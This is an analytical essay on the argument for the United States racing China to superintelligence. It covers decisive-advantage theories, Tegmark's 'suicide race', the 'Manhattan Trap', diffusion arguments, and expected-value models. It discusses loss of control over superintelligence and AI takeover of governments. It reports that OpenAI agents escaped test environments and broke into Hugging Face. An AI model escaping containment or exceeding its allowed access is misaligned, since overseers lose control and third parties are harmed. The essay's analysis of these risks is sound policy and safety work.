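Anthropic has been blunter in the past. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a pitch deck, reported by TechCrunch, in which the company predicted that those with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This was a forecast to investors about companies, not countries, but it still describes a contest with a winner.

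I think the paper's call for urgency assumes that an AI lead reinforces itself, while its reassurance assumes that the contest never ends. If leads always need renewing, missing the chance in 2026 would set the United States back a year or two, and it could try to win that advantage back. Anthropic instead describes a "breakaway opportunity" and a window that may close. But it also attributes China's ability to keep up to smuggling, renting and copying, which suggests that rivals can erode an AI lead, at least when nobody works hard to stop them.

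### How the idea reached Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* is a critical history of how the idea entered American policy. It is based on a forthcoming paper whose co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, had a role in this history. The foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two of the institutions that shaped the policy.

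American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones get ahead. Neither argument depended on the idea that the winner would gain permanent control.

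The theory reached the American government through people who came to work there. In 2021 a national commission on AI, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who worked on the commission, had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. He was later one of several officials behind the Biden administration's chip controls of October 2022. After OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, the idea spread among American policymakers that AGI was close, would come suddenly, and would give whoever built it first a decisive strategic advantage. In the administration's last weeks, Axios reporters wrote that its every move was "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

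Transformer says that belief in irreversible dominance partly drove the containment strategy. But by its own timeline, the largest step, the 2022 export controls, came before that belief became popular in the administration. Ordinary worries about the Chinese military could also explain those controls. The case that the belief influenced policy is stronger for the two years that followed.

The Trump administration still wanted to beat China but changed what winning meant. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said it meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong". Sacks and the chipmaker Nvidia argued for selling China chips to keep it dependent on them, which makes sense if no decisive moment is coming. Anthropic wants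 to win by withholding the same chips. Companies have also cited the race to oppose safety laws and to seek government contracts and looser copyright rules, and Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and now manages more than $1.5 billion.

### What officials said in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a Washington event hosted by the news site Breitbart that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him as saying that if the Chinese were to pull away, "then nothing else would matter". His reasoning was that American military spending would no longer be enough to protect the country, according to a report by the news agency EFE carried in CNN Chile's *Estados Unidos* (2026).

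Bessent's September remarks were stronger than his earlier statements. In the spring he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another nation "set the global standard", Transformer reports. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The September remarks came weeks before a planned meeting between the two countries' leaders (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*), so he may have been speaking partly to an audience in Beijing.

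Five days after Bessent spoke, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026) reports that he then repeated the slogan in capital letters on his platform Truth Social, in a post where he named Amodei and argued that China would gain most from a slowdown.

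Trump targeted Amodei because Amodei had said, the day before Trump's Irish remarks, that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up. In June, Amodei had already called for "serious and binding regulation", writing that the risks had clearly arrived. But in the ChinaTalk interview he had called the argument Trump used against him, that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down, "absolutely correct".

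By November, Bessent was describing a dialogue with China on "super intelligence", with no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

### Where permanence is stated and where it is implied

Some of these sources claim that whoever builds superintelligence first would set the rules for AI, and others claim that they would gain lasting dominance on Earth. These are the two weaker of the three claims set out earlier.

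| Source | Strength of claim | Permanence |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 essay | Lasting dominance on Earth, by a coalition | Stated as a hope |
| Aschenbrenner | Lasting dominance on Earth | Stated, for a dictator's rule |
| Anthropic, 2028 paper | Setting the rules, with a military edge | Denied in one passage, implied in others |
| Biden officials, in Transformer's account | Lasting dominance on Earth | Stated, but second-hand |
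| Sacks, in Transformer's account | Setting standards and winning markets | Absent |
| Bessent, September 2026 | Dominance on Earth | Implied |
| Trump, September 2026 | Too vague to place | Implied at most |

Amadori and colleagues sort these views differently, citing Amodei and Aschenbrenner together under a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first to build superintelligence could easily neutralise everyone else's defences. This description fits Aschenbrenner well but Amodei less well, since his coalition hopes to bargain. Amadori and colleagues note that some proponents would use a lead for diplomacy. They add that the doctrine, like the winner-takes-all premise, assumes that the builders can control what they build.

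None of these arguments for beating China depends on humanity settling space. The closest is Aschenbrenner's fear that the winner could "lock in their grand plan for humanity", and even he describes the stakes as the survival of freedom and democracy "for the next century and beyond". Those stakes are already high, so a reader who finds talk of galaxies absurd can still accept the whole case against letting China win.

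These writers also fear a different kind of permanence from the one they hope for. A dictator who could never be overthrown would combine a singleton with lock-in, since nobody could change either the ruler or his aims. An "eternal 1991" might be close to a singleton with much less lock-in, because voters in the leading democracies could still change their views and replace their governments. But that holds only while those governments depend on their citizens. Technology that let a dictator rule without relying on his police would let an elected president do the same, and Aschenbrenner admits that anyone with such power would find it hard to resist using it. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei drew absolute red lines against democracies using AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. He was less categorical about autonomous weapons, and his main worry was that too few people would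 have their "fingers on the button".

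## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Some of the firmest opponents of racing agree with Aschenbrenner that the first superintelligence might be powerful enough to overwhelm every army on Earth, and conclude that nobody should hurry to build it. They mostly dispute the fifth premise, that racing raises the chance of a good winner by more than it raises the chance of disaster.

### Tegmark's suicide race

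Max Tegmark set out his case against the entente strategy in an October 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*. In an arms race, he writes, the winner ends up better off than the loser. In a "suicide race", both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race, for these reasons:

1. If the West scales up its AI quickly to beat China, China will almost certainly do the same.
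2. Both sides will then cut corners on safety.
3. Developers will probably learn how to build AGI before anyone learns how to control it.
4. Whichever country finishes first will therefore lose power to its own machine, and so will everyone else.

The third step matters most. It requires only that AGI come before a solution to the control problem, not that it come soon. Tegmark's evidence is that companies spend much less on controlling AI than on making it more capable, and that most of their alignment work trains models not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to want bad things. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. He argues that a company claiming to have a secret plan is lying, because a company with a real one would publish it so that a rival who won the race could control its AGI. That seems too quick to me, because a company that expects to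 win, or whose safety methods would also help rivals build stronger models, has a reason to keep its plan secret.

Eliezer Yudkowsky once hoped to build a friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one. He now argues, in his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence would kill everyone regardless of who built it. If they are right, it makes no difference whether the builder is American or Chinese.

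Supporters of racing usually reply that a rival may be more careless. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that projects linked to the CCP "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Anthropic adds in its 2028 paper that none of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had disclosed tests of whether their models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

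This reply works only if controlling superintelligence is moderately difficult and the careful developer stays careful while racing. If control is easy, a careless developer will manage it too, and if it is close to impossible, even a careful one will fail, so in either case safety doesn't depend on who builds superintelligence.

Recent incidents at American AI companies support Tegmark's claim that control is lagging behind ability, though the systems involved were far from superintelligent and did little damage. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents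 happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Amodei still thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

Tegmark wants companies to keep developing "tool AI" at full speed, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. He would hold back AGI until its developers could give quantitative safety guarantees, as the makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors do. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and then to press other countries to follow.

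The comparison with medicines is imperfect. Each country can protect its citizens from dangerous drugs with its own rules, since a drug sold only in China harms people in China, but an uncontrollable AGI built there would endanger Americans whatever American law required. Self-interest gives each government a good reason to restrain its own companies, but its citizens are safe only if the other government does the same.

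### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) make a more careful argument that doesn't depend on Tegmark's pessimism about control. They examine what else the assumptions of people who want to race imply, without endorsing those assumptions.

The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require it to arrive suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvement, and to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second assumption is that governments are fairly rational, care most about their own survival, and understand what superintelligence would mean. A government that didn't understand this would have no reason to race. Katzke and Futerman argue that three dangers follow from these assumptions.

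Racing to build superintelligence could provoke a war. If one country is about to make another's nuclear weapons useless, the threatened country has a reason to attack first. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid a serious risk of such an attack. Its rivals might not have grasped what superintelligence means, but then they aren't racing and the leader needn't race either. It might hide the project, but rivals can watch its electricity use, supply chains and researchers. Or its rivals might think they can still win, in which case the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

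A lead long enough to give the leader time to be careful, as Amodei and Aschenbrenner want, may also be long enough to provoke an attack. Bauschard similarly argues that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about which of them is stronger. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make them quick to attack in a crisis.

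This shows that a rival would have a motive to attack, but not how likely an attack is. Katzke and Futerman concede that full nuclear retaliation would threaten the attacker about as much as losing the race would, but they think the rival might gamble on a limited strike. The rival might also steal the work, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project. Theft would be safer for everyone than a strike, but it would wipe out much of the leader's advantage.

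Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that it is more likely, and worse, if the racers are right about the military advantage. An AI that could defeat every army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. The AI would have such an advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, which would leave developers little time to adapt methods they had tested on weaker systems. Competition would also draw money and people away from work on control. These arguments support the conclusion that the risk is higher than it would be with slow progress, but they don't quite support the summary's claim that the probability is "high".

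The few people in charge of the winning project would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Racing also requires speed and secrecy, so the public would have little say in how the system was built. So a democracy that won the race could stop being democratic.

### A dilemma of trust

Racing might still be rational for each country even if it is bad for both, as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers make the situation a "trust dilemma" instead, in which each side prefers to hold back if it believes the other will too. Their illustrative payoffs follow, and higher numbers are better.

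| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10 for each | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | 1 for each |

(Katzke and Futerman appear to have printed the two players' payoffs in the reverse of the usual order. In the usual order, holding back would always be better, which contradicts their explanation.)

Let p be the probability that B holds back. A can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back if p is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. This threshold is low, but it depends heavily on the value of winning alone, which is set at 2 here. If winning alone were worth 9, A would need to be more than 50% confident that B would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and A would always race. Tegmark would put the value near zero, because he expects the winner to lose control.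 Aschenbrenner would put it much higher.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Tegmark has since described a camp within AI safety that wants to "race to superintelligence safely" because it thinks superintelligence is coming anyway. In a trust dilemma, that belief can be self-fulfilling, because if each side is sure the other will race, both race even though both would have preferred not to.

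The table also shows why unilateral restraint worries people: the side that holds back alone gets 0, the worst result. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes this objection to Amodei's proposals. According to Bauschard, however, Amodei would have democracies slow down only as much as their lead allows. Katzke and Futerman want both sides to hold back under an agreement that each can verify. If such an agreement is impossible, their case for cooperation is much weaker.

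Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, accepts more risk. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks nearly the opposite. He argues on Noahpinion that China is much more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead, and Anthropic agrees. An American lead does give China more to gain from a deal, but also a reason to refuse one that would keep it in second place.

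### Winning, and then what?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks people who want to race to suppose that America gets AGI a year or two before China, and then asks them, "Then what?" China would know that AGI is possible, could copy or steal much of the method, and would have every reason to hurry.

Gwern complains that advocates of racing don't say what the winner would do with its lead, or why a government would really do it. The winner could use its AI to hack Chinese projects on a massive scale. It could ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could share the technology with China to appease it. Or it could do nothing and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10% before the Chinese systems arrived. But if the winner lets everyone else catch up, a lead of a year or two doesn't settle anything permanently.

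Gwern compares this with the American nuclear monopoly in 1945. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack Moscow with nuclear weapons at once, which could in theory have preserved the monopoly, but "that plan was never going to happen". Gwern also rejects the idea that the winner could ask its AGIs for a plan, because the only plans that would work might be ones its government would refuse to carry out.

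The complaint applies to Bessent and Trump, who in September 2026 spoke of winning without explaining what the United States would do next. It applies less well to Amodei and Aschenbrenner, who both want to offer China a bargain from a position of strength. But Gwern's question returns if China refuses, because the coalition then has to attack, stay ahead indefinitely, or watch its rival catch up.

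If AI progress sped up further progress so much that nobody could close a one-year gap, the leader might not need to enforce its lead. A temporary lead is also useful while it lasts, for instance for the software repairs that Anthropic describes, but those uses fall far short of control of the future. Bauschard, who thinks the United States should keep competing, wants anyone who talks about a lead to specify which abilities it covers and whether it would survive the next model release. For example, an American company might have the best model in September and a Chinese company might have it in October.

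### How much safety a lead can buy

Amodei, like Aschenbrenner, wants to use part of a lead on safety. In early 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, he gave ChinaTalk the same example of using six months of a two-year lead. A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival. Speeding up leaves less time for caution, so Amodei favours export controls, which slow the rival instead.

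By September 2026 he wanted to start slowing AI development. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and he wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

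But the lead may not be that long. In May, Anthropic said it was "at least several months". Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks even two years would be too little and that making the risk very small would take "many years".

Parrack answers by measuring the lead in computing power instead of months. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Because extra compute gives diminishing returns, the American laboratory's research would be about 1.9 times as fast at equal ability. On those figures, if it stopped completely for six months, it would need about seven more to make up the loss. It could also match China's pace with a fraction of its compute and use the rest for safety. Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety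 Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years.

I think this is the best reply to the claim that caution is too risky for America, but it assumes the rival can't take the results. Parrack himself calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal models or copy them by distillation, and he says the leading laboratories are not on course to keep out a determined state.

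The measures put forward so far would use up little of the lead. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland projects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's own 14-day trial period would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. Both figures are medians from an uncertain model, but they are far short of a year or two.

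### Which disagreements are about values

Most of these disputes are about facts: whether researchers can solve control in the time a lead provides, whether a rival would copy restraint or exploit it, whether that rival would attack, and whether a leader would slow down. Better evidence could in principle change minds on both sides. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei told people who want a pause that their "number one task" should be to produce evidence of the danger strong enough to persuade rival governments.

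People can agree on every probability and still disagree about racing. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, with human survival at stake. It also sees a 20% chance that, if it holds back, China will build superintelligence and leave America either facing an uncontrolled AI or at China's mercy. A government that considers being at China's mercy as bad as losing control of the AI will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

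Someone who cares mainly about human survival should decide differently. If Chinese developers are also 10% likely to lose control, holding back leaves only a 2% chance of that disaster (10% of 20%). Building first would be safer for humanity only if Chinese developers were more than 50% likely to lose control. The physicist Arthur Compton also put survival first when he discussed the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He said it was better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

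A commenter on Tegmark's essay also sees the central question as whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. The answer depends partly on how likely each outcome is, and the commenter guesses that Amodei considers permanent authoritarianism much more likely. It also depends on how bad a permanent dictatorship would be compared with extinction, and on whether one country may take such a risk on behalf of everyone else.

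A few people don't think losing control would be bad. Tegmark cites the AI researcher Richard Sutton and the entrepreneur Guillaume Verdon, who see replacement by smarter machines as a worthy next stage of evolution. He replies that all of humanity should have a say in that, and predicts that their view would lose a global referendum.

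## The case that no one can win AI outright

Other critics of racing think the winner would not gain the power to defeat every army on Earth, which Tegmark, Katzke and Futerman fear. They see AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through a whole economy instead of staying in a few industries. Countries gain power from such a technology much more by using it widely over decades than by inventing the best version first. If these critics are right, the first country to build superintelligence would get a head start but not control of the long-term future, and the first premise of the argument for racing is false.

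People who make this case think AI is important, and some of them very much want the United States to come out ahead. They disagree with advocates of racing about what the contest consists of.

### Ding's diffusion marathon

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has made the best-known case for this view. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he argues that America is training for the wrong race. He expects a "diffusion marathon", in which countries spend decades working AI into their economies, while national security circles picture a sprint that the first country to build AGI will win within a few years. In the South China Morning Post interview *China vs. USA* (2026), he says the marathon has no obvious finish line.

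Ding's theory connects technology to power through economic growth. A general-purpose technology makes many industries more productive, but only after businesses have adopted it and other inventors have supplied whatever else it needs to be useful. The country that does this most thoroughly grows faster for longer, and its growth eventually pays for military strength and influence abroad. He therefore distinguishes two abilities that people often conflate. Innovation capacity is a country's ability to invent things new to the world, commonly measured by research budgets and university rankings. Diffusion capacity is its ability to put those inventions into ordinary use, for example in small businesses in Iowa or in the inland Chinese province of Qinghai.

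Electricity shows how long this can take. Ding says that American productivity rose only four decades after the first electric dynamo, because the gains depended on complementary inventions such as the steam turbine. Factories had to change too. Many owners first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. They gained more when they gave every machine its own motor and could arrange the machines to suit the work. A country that invented a better dynamo in the meantime would have gained little from it until its factories made those changes.

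Ding contrasts America with the Soviet Union, which he calls an innovation leader in electricity, and says the United States had spread the technology most widely by 1970. This comparison is weaker evidence because the Soviet Union did not exist until 1922, when the long American delay was nearly over, and central planning held its economy back in ways unrelated to electricity. Americans also invented much electrical equipment. The case shows that invention isn't enough, though it may still matter considerably.

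People who accept the theory can disagree about which country it favours. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), Ding told a Senate committee that China was "far from being a science and technology superpower" when judged by diffusion. Ding's *China's AI Implementation Gap* cites regulatory obstacles and China's limited adoption of earlier information technologies. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) accepts that deployment decides who gains power, but says China may already be years ahead in deploying AI, which is at work in its ports, power grids and hospitals.

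The South China Morning Post interview dates from January 2026, before most of that year's advances. By then the Trump administration had taken up some of Ding's language, and its AI action plan named slow adoption as the main bottleneck. But Ding compared the plan to treating a sprained ankle while the patient bleeds out, because he thinks the administration has done far more to damage America's ability to spread AI than to help it.

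### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made their version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and they object to treating it as something like a separate species. Many readers took the word to mean "unimpressive", so they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul.

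Like Ding, they separate the invention of a technology from the products built on it and from the spread of those products. AI abilities can therefore advance quickly in the laboratory while most of their effects outside it arrive slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They treat this delay as a starting point for analysis and ask whether drug testing could be made faster.

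They have not abandoned the framework despite AI's progress in 2026. In November, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but expect human and organisational change to do more to set the pace. In his July talk, however, Narayanan says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research.

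Narayanan concedes a lot with that condition, because many advocates of racing expect a discontinuity of this kind. If he had said nothing more, the two sides would disagree only about whether it will happen. But he adds that even if companies achieve recursive self-improvement, no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. This second claim conflicts with the winner-takes-all premise, since it implies that the world would still change slowly after a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

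How quickly AI is deployed depends partly on politics. On the podcast Capitalisn't, an interviewer asked Narayanan whether the race with China could override the traditional brakes on deployment. He answered that this was "absolutely something to worry about", and called talk of a Manhattan Project for AGI "deeply misguided". A government that believes the race will be short may remove some of the delays that would otherwise have made it long.

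### What lies between a better model and power

Jacob Stokes examines that gap in *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Superpowers and AGI* argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, and sets out a framework of mechanisms by which Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. The winner-takes-all premise, by contrast, assumes that the first country to build AGI can only gain.

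Bauschard asks how a small lead in frontier models would produce military domination, and says advocates of racing play down manufacturing, energy, engineering talent, minerals, alliances, logistics and public finances. If a country leads in models but makes few drones and ships, its rival might get more military use out of slightly worse AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American policy rests on "unspecified advantages" that China would gain from reaching AGI first.

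Overwhelming military superiority often fails to bring control. States fight most wars for limited aims and with only part of their strength; the two world wars were exceptions. The United States had an economy roughly a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's, and better weapons of almost every kind. It spent about $2.3 trillion on the war there and withdrew in 2021, when the Taliban returned to power. American leaders could have used far more force, but victory wasn't important enough to them. The Gulf War of 1991, Aschenbrenner's main example, was also a limited war. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait and stopped, and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years.

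These cases show that governments often don't turn military superiority into control, but they don't show that a decisive strategic advantage is impossible, since a country can have one without using it. AI could also weaken the reasons for restraint. Governments hold back largely because wars are expensive and kill their own soldiers, and robot armies could reduce both the expense and the deaths. An occupier also needs police, interpreters and officials, and capable AI might do much of their work. Finally, a war over superintelligence might not stay limited, since each side could think its survival was at stake.

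### The reply from believers in a decisive lead

People who expect a decisive lead think AI could design better AI and do the work of putting it to use. With electricity, engineers and managers had to do both. Electrification took four decades partly because people had to invent turbines, train engineers and learn by trial and error how to lay out a factory. If millions of copies of an AI could do that work at many times human speed, much of the delay would disappear. The histories that Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would then be a poor guide, because in all of them people had to spread the technology.

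The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can do everything a human can, including managing other AIs. theahura proposes developing such AI by paying people to record themselves doing a job, then training the next model on the recordings. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 458* that if AI advances as much as he thinks it will, nobody can treat it as a normal technology.

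In Patel's summary (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that humans would have very little chance of competing with. It wouldn't need to spread through the economy first. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

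Some of the delays in these histories would remain despite all this. Researchers running a clinical trial have to wait to see whether patients get better, and voters and courts can refuse changes however quickly an AI proposes them. theahura argues that nobody has identified a task AI can never learn, which may be true but is little help in estimating how long the learning will take. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, add that developers don't have to aim at replacing human labour and could instead use AI to make teams of people more capable. This is a good answer to the claim that full automation is inevitable, but a weaker answer to the argument for racing, because companies that believe in the race have a reason to choose automation.

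The diffusion argument is weakest for cyberattacks. As Anthropic points out, an intelligence agency can start using a model within weeks to find software vulnerabilities, without waiting for factories or hospitals to adopt it. Ding's theory concerns power that comes from long-run growth, so it doesn't rule out a sudden advantage of this kind. Slow diffusion also doesn't guarantee that rivals stay level. In an economic model from RAND, deploying AI widely helps a country improve it, and the profits pay for more infrastructure, so a country that leads in diffusion could also widen its lead.

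Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, alliances and logistics irrelevant. Katzke and Futerman raise the same problem about an AI that could defeat every army.

### What would count against each side

Kapoor and colleagues think AI has improved much faster at tasks with easily checked answers than at open-ended ones. To test this, they asked frontier agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence only about the agents of mid-2026, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with newer ones. If reviewers start accepting the papers, the group will lose one of its main reasons for doubting that recursive self-improvement is close.

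Success on that test would not refute their claim that the world changes slowly. It would count against that claim if AI systems reorganised companies or government departments with little human help, so that changes that used to take ten years took one. Ding's theory would be hard to defend if the country with the best models pulled far ahead in productivity within a few years, even though its rival had spread older models just as widely.

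The believers' view would be weaker if AI came to do nearly all the research at a leading laboratory and progress didn't speed up. It would be weakened just as much if progress sped up but armies, hospitals and factories kept changing at their usual pace and countries with year-old models got almost the same benefit. Today's adoption figures can't settle the question. The historian of technology Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, finds that people are adopting generative AI in such an ordinary way that "It's boring even", but the believers' prediction is about systems that won't need people to adopt them.

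The most informative evidence may therefore come late, once AI research is already largely automated. Until then, governments have to act on probabilities. The forecasters Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo differ less than their two camps' slogans suggest. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both think a plan is necessary, and that America should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be needed.

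## How astronomical stakes become a reason to race

Whether to race depends not only on estimates like Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50%, but also on how bad a rival's victory would be and how much danger the race itself adds. A short calculation combines these factors and shows where astronomical stakes affect the result.

Let p be the chance that AI escapes human control, an outcome worth 0. Let q be the chance that our side wins if that doesn't happen, and let our side's future be worth 1. A rival's future is worth r on the same scale. If r is 0, a rival's victory is as bad as losing control to a machine, and if r is 1, it makes no difference who wins. The expected value of a policy is then

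$$(1-p)\,[\,r + q(1-r)\,]$$

The bracketed term is the value of a future that humans control. That future is worth at least r whoever wins, and an additional 1 − r if our side does.

Suppose that racing raises q from 0.5 to 0.8 but also raises p from 0.10 to 0.20. These numbers and all the inputs in the examples below are illustrative.

| Value of the rival's future (r) | Race | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
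| 0 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| about 0.66 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| 0.8 | 0.768 | 0.81 |

At these odds, someone should race if they think a rival's future would be worthless, but not if they think it would be 80% as good as ours.

Racing looks best when r is 0, but setting r to 0 is an extreme view. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that states would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI, which puts r above 0. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship would be worse than extinction would set r below 0.

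A higher r doesn't always favour restraint, though. In the example, holding back lets the rival win half the time, so a more tolerable rival makes holding back more attractive. But if the alternative to racing is an agreement that nobody builds superintelligence, a more tolerable rival makes losing the race less frightening, so breaking the agreement is more tempting.

The example also assumes that the rival doesn't respond. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If the rival speeds up by the same amount, q stays at 0.5 while p still rises to 0.20. Racing then has a lower expected value than not racing (0.40 versus 0.45), even when r is 0.

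In the game-theoretic model by Roussel and colleagues, whether a state should pause depends heavily on whether its rival does. A safe victory is worth 1 and loss of control is worth −C. In a winner-takes-all race, defeat is worth 0, so on the scale used here r equals C/(1 + C). In their first example, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If two states are evenly matched and one pauses, the other can raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 82% by racing. Their formulas imply that the second state should pause as well if r is above about 0.61. If the rival is racing, pausing makes sense only if r is above about 0.90.

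Katja Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race*, on World Spirit Sock Puppet, uses an analogy to distinguish a race that people are running from one that is worth winning. Several cities hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city can't tell what is inside from how hard the others are pulling.

### Why the size of the universe cancels out

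None of these results depends on how big the prize is. If we multiply every outcome by V, the value of everything humanity could do with 20 billion galaxies, then at r = 0 racing is worth 0.64V and holding back 0.45V, so racing is still better by the same ratio. At r = 0.8 racing is still worse than holding back, and the gap grows with V.

A larger V does make ordinary losses matter less by comparison. Racing might mean losing money, jobs or privacy, or even fighting a limited war. If its advantage is 0.19V, it outweighs losses of up to 19 when V is 100, and almost any earthly loss when V is 10²⁰. But someone who concludes that holding back is better can use the same reasoning to dismiss the losses it causes, such as cures that arrive ten years late, so astronomical stakes become a reason to race only for people whose other estimates already favour racing.

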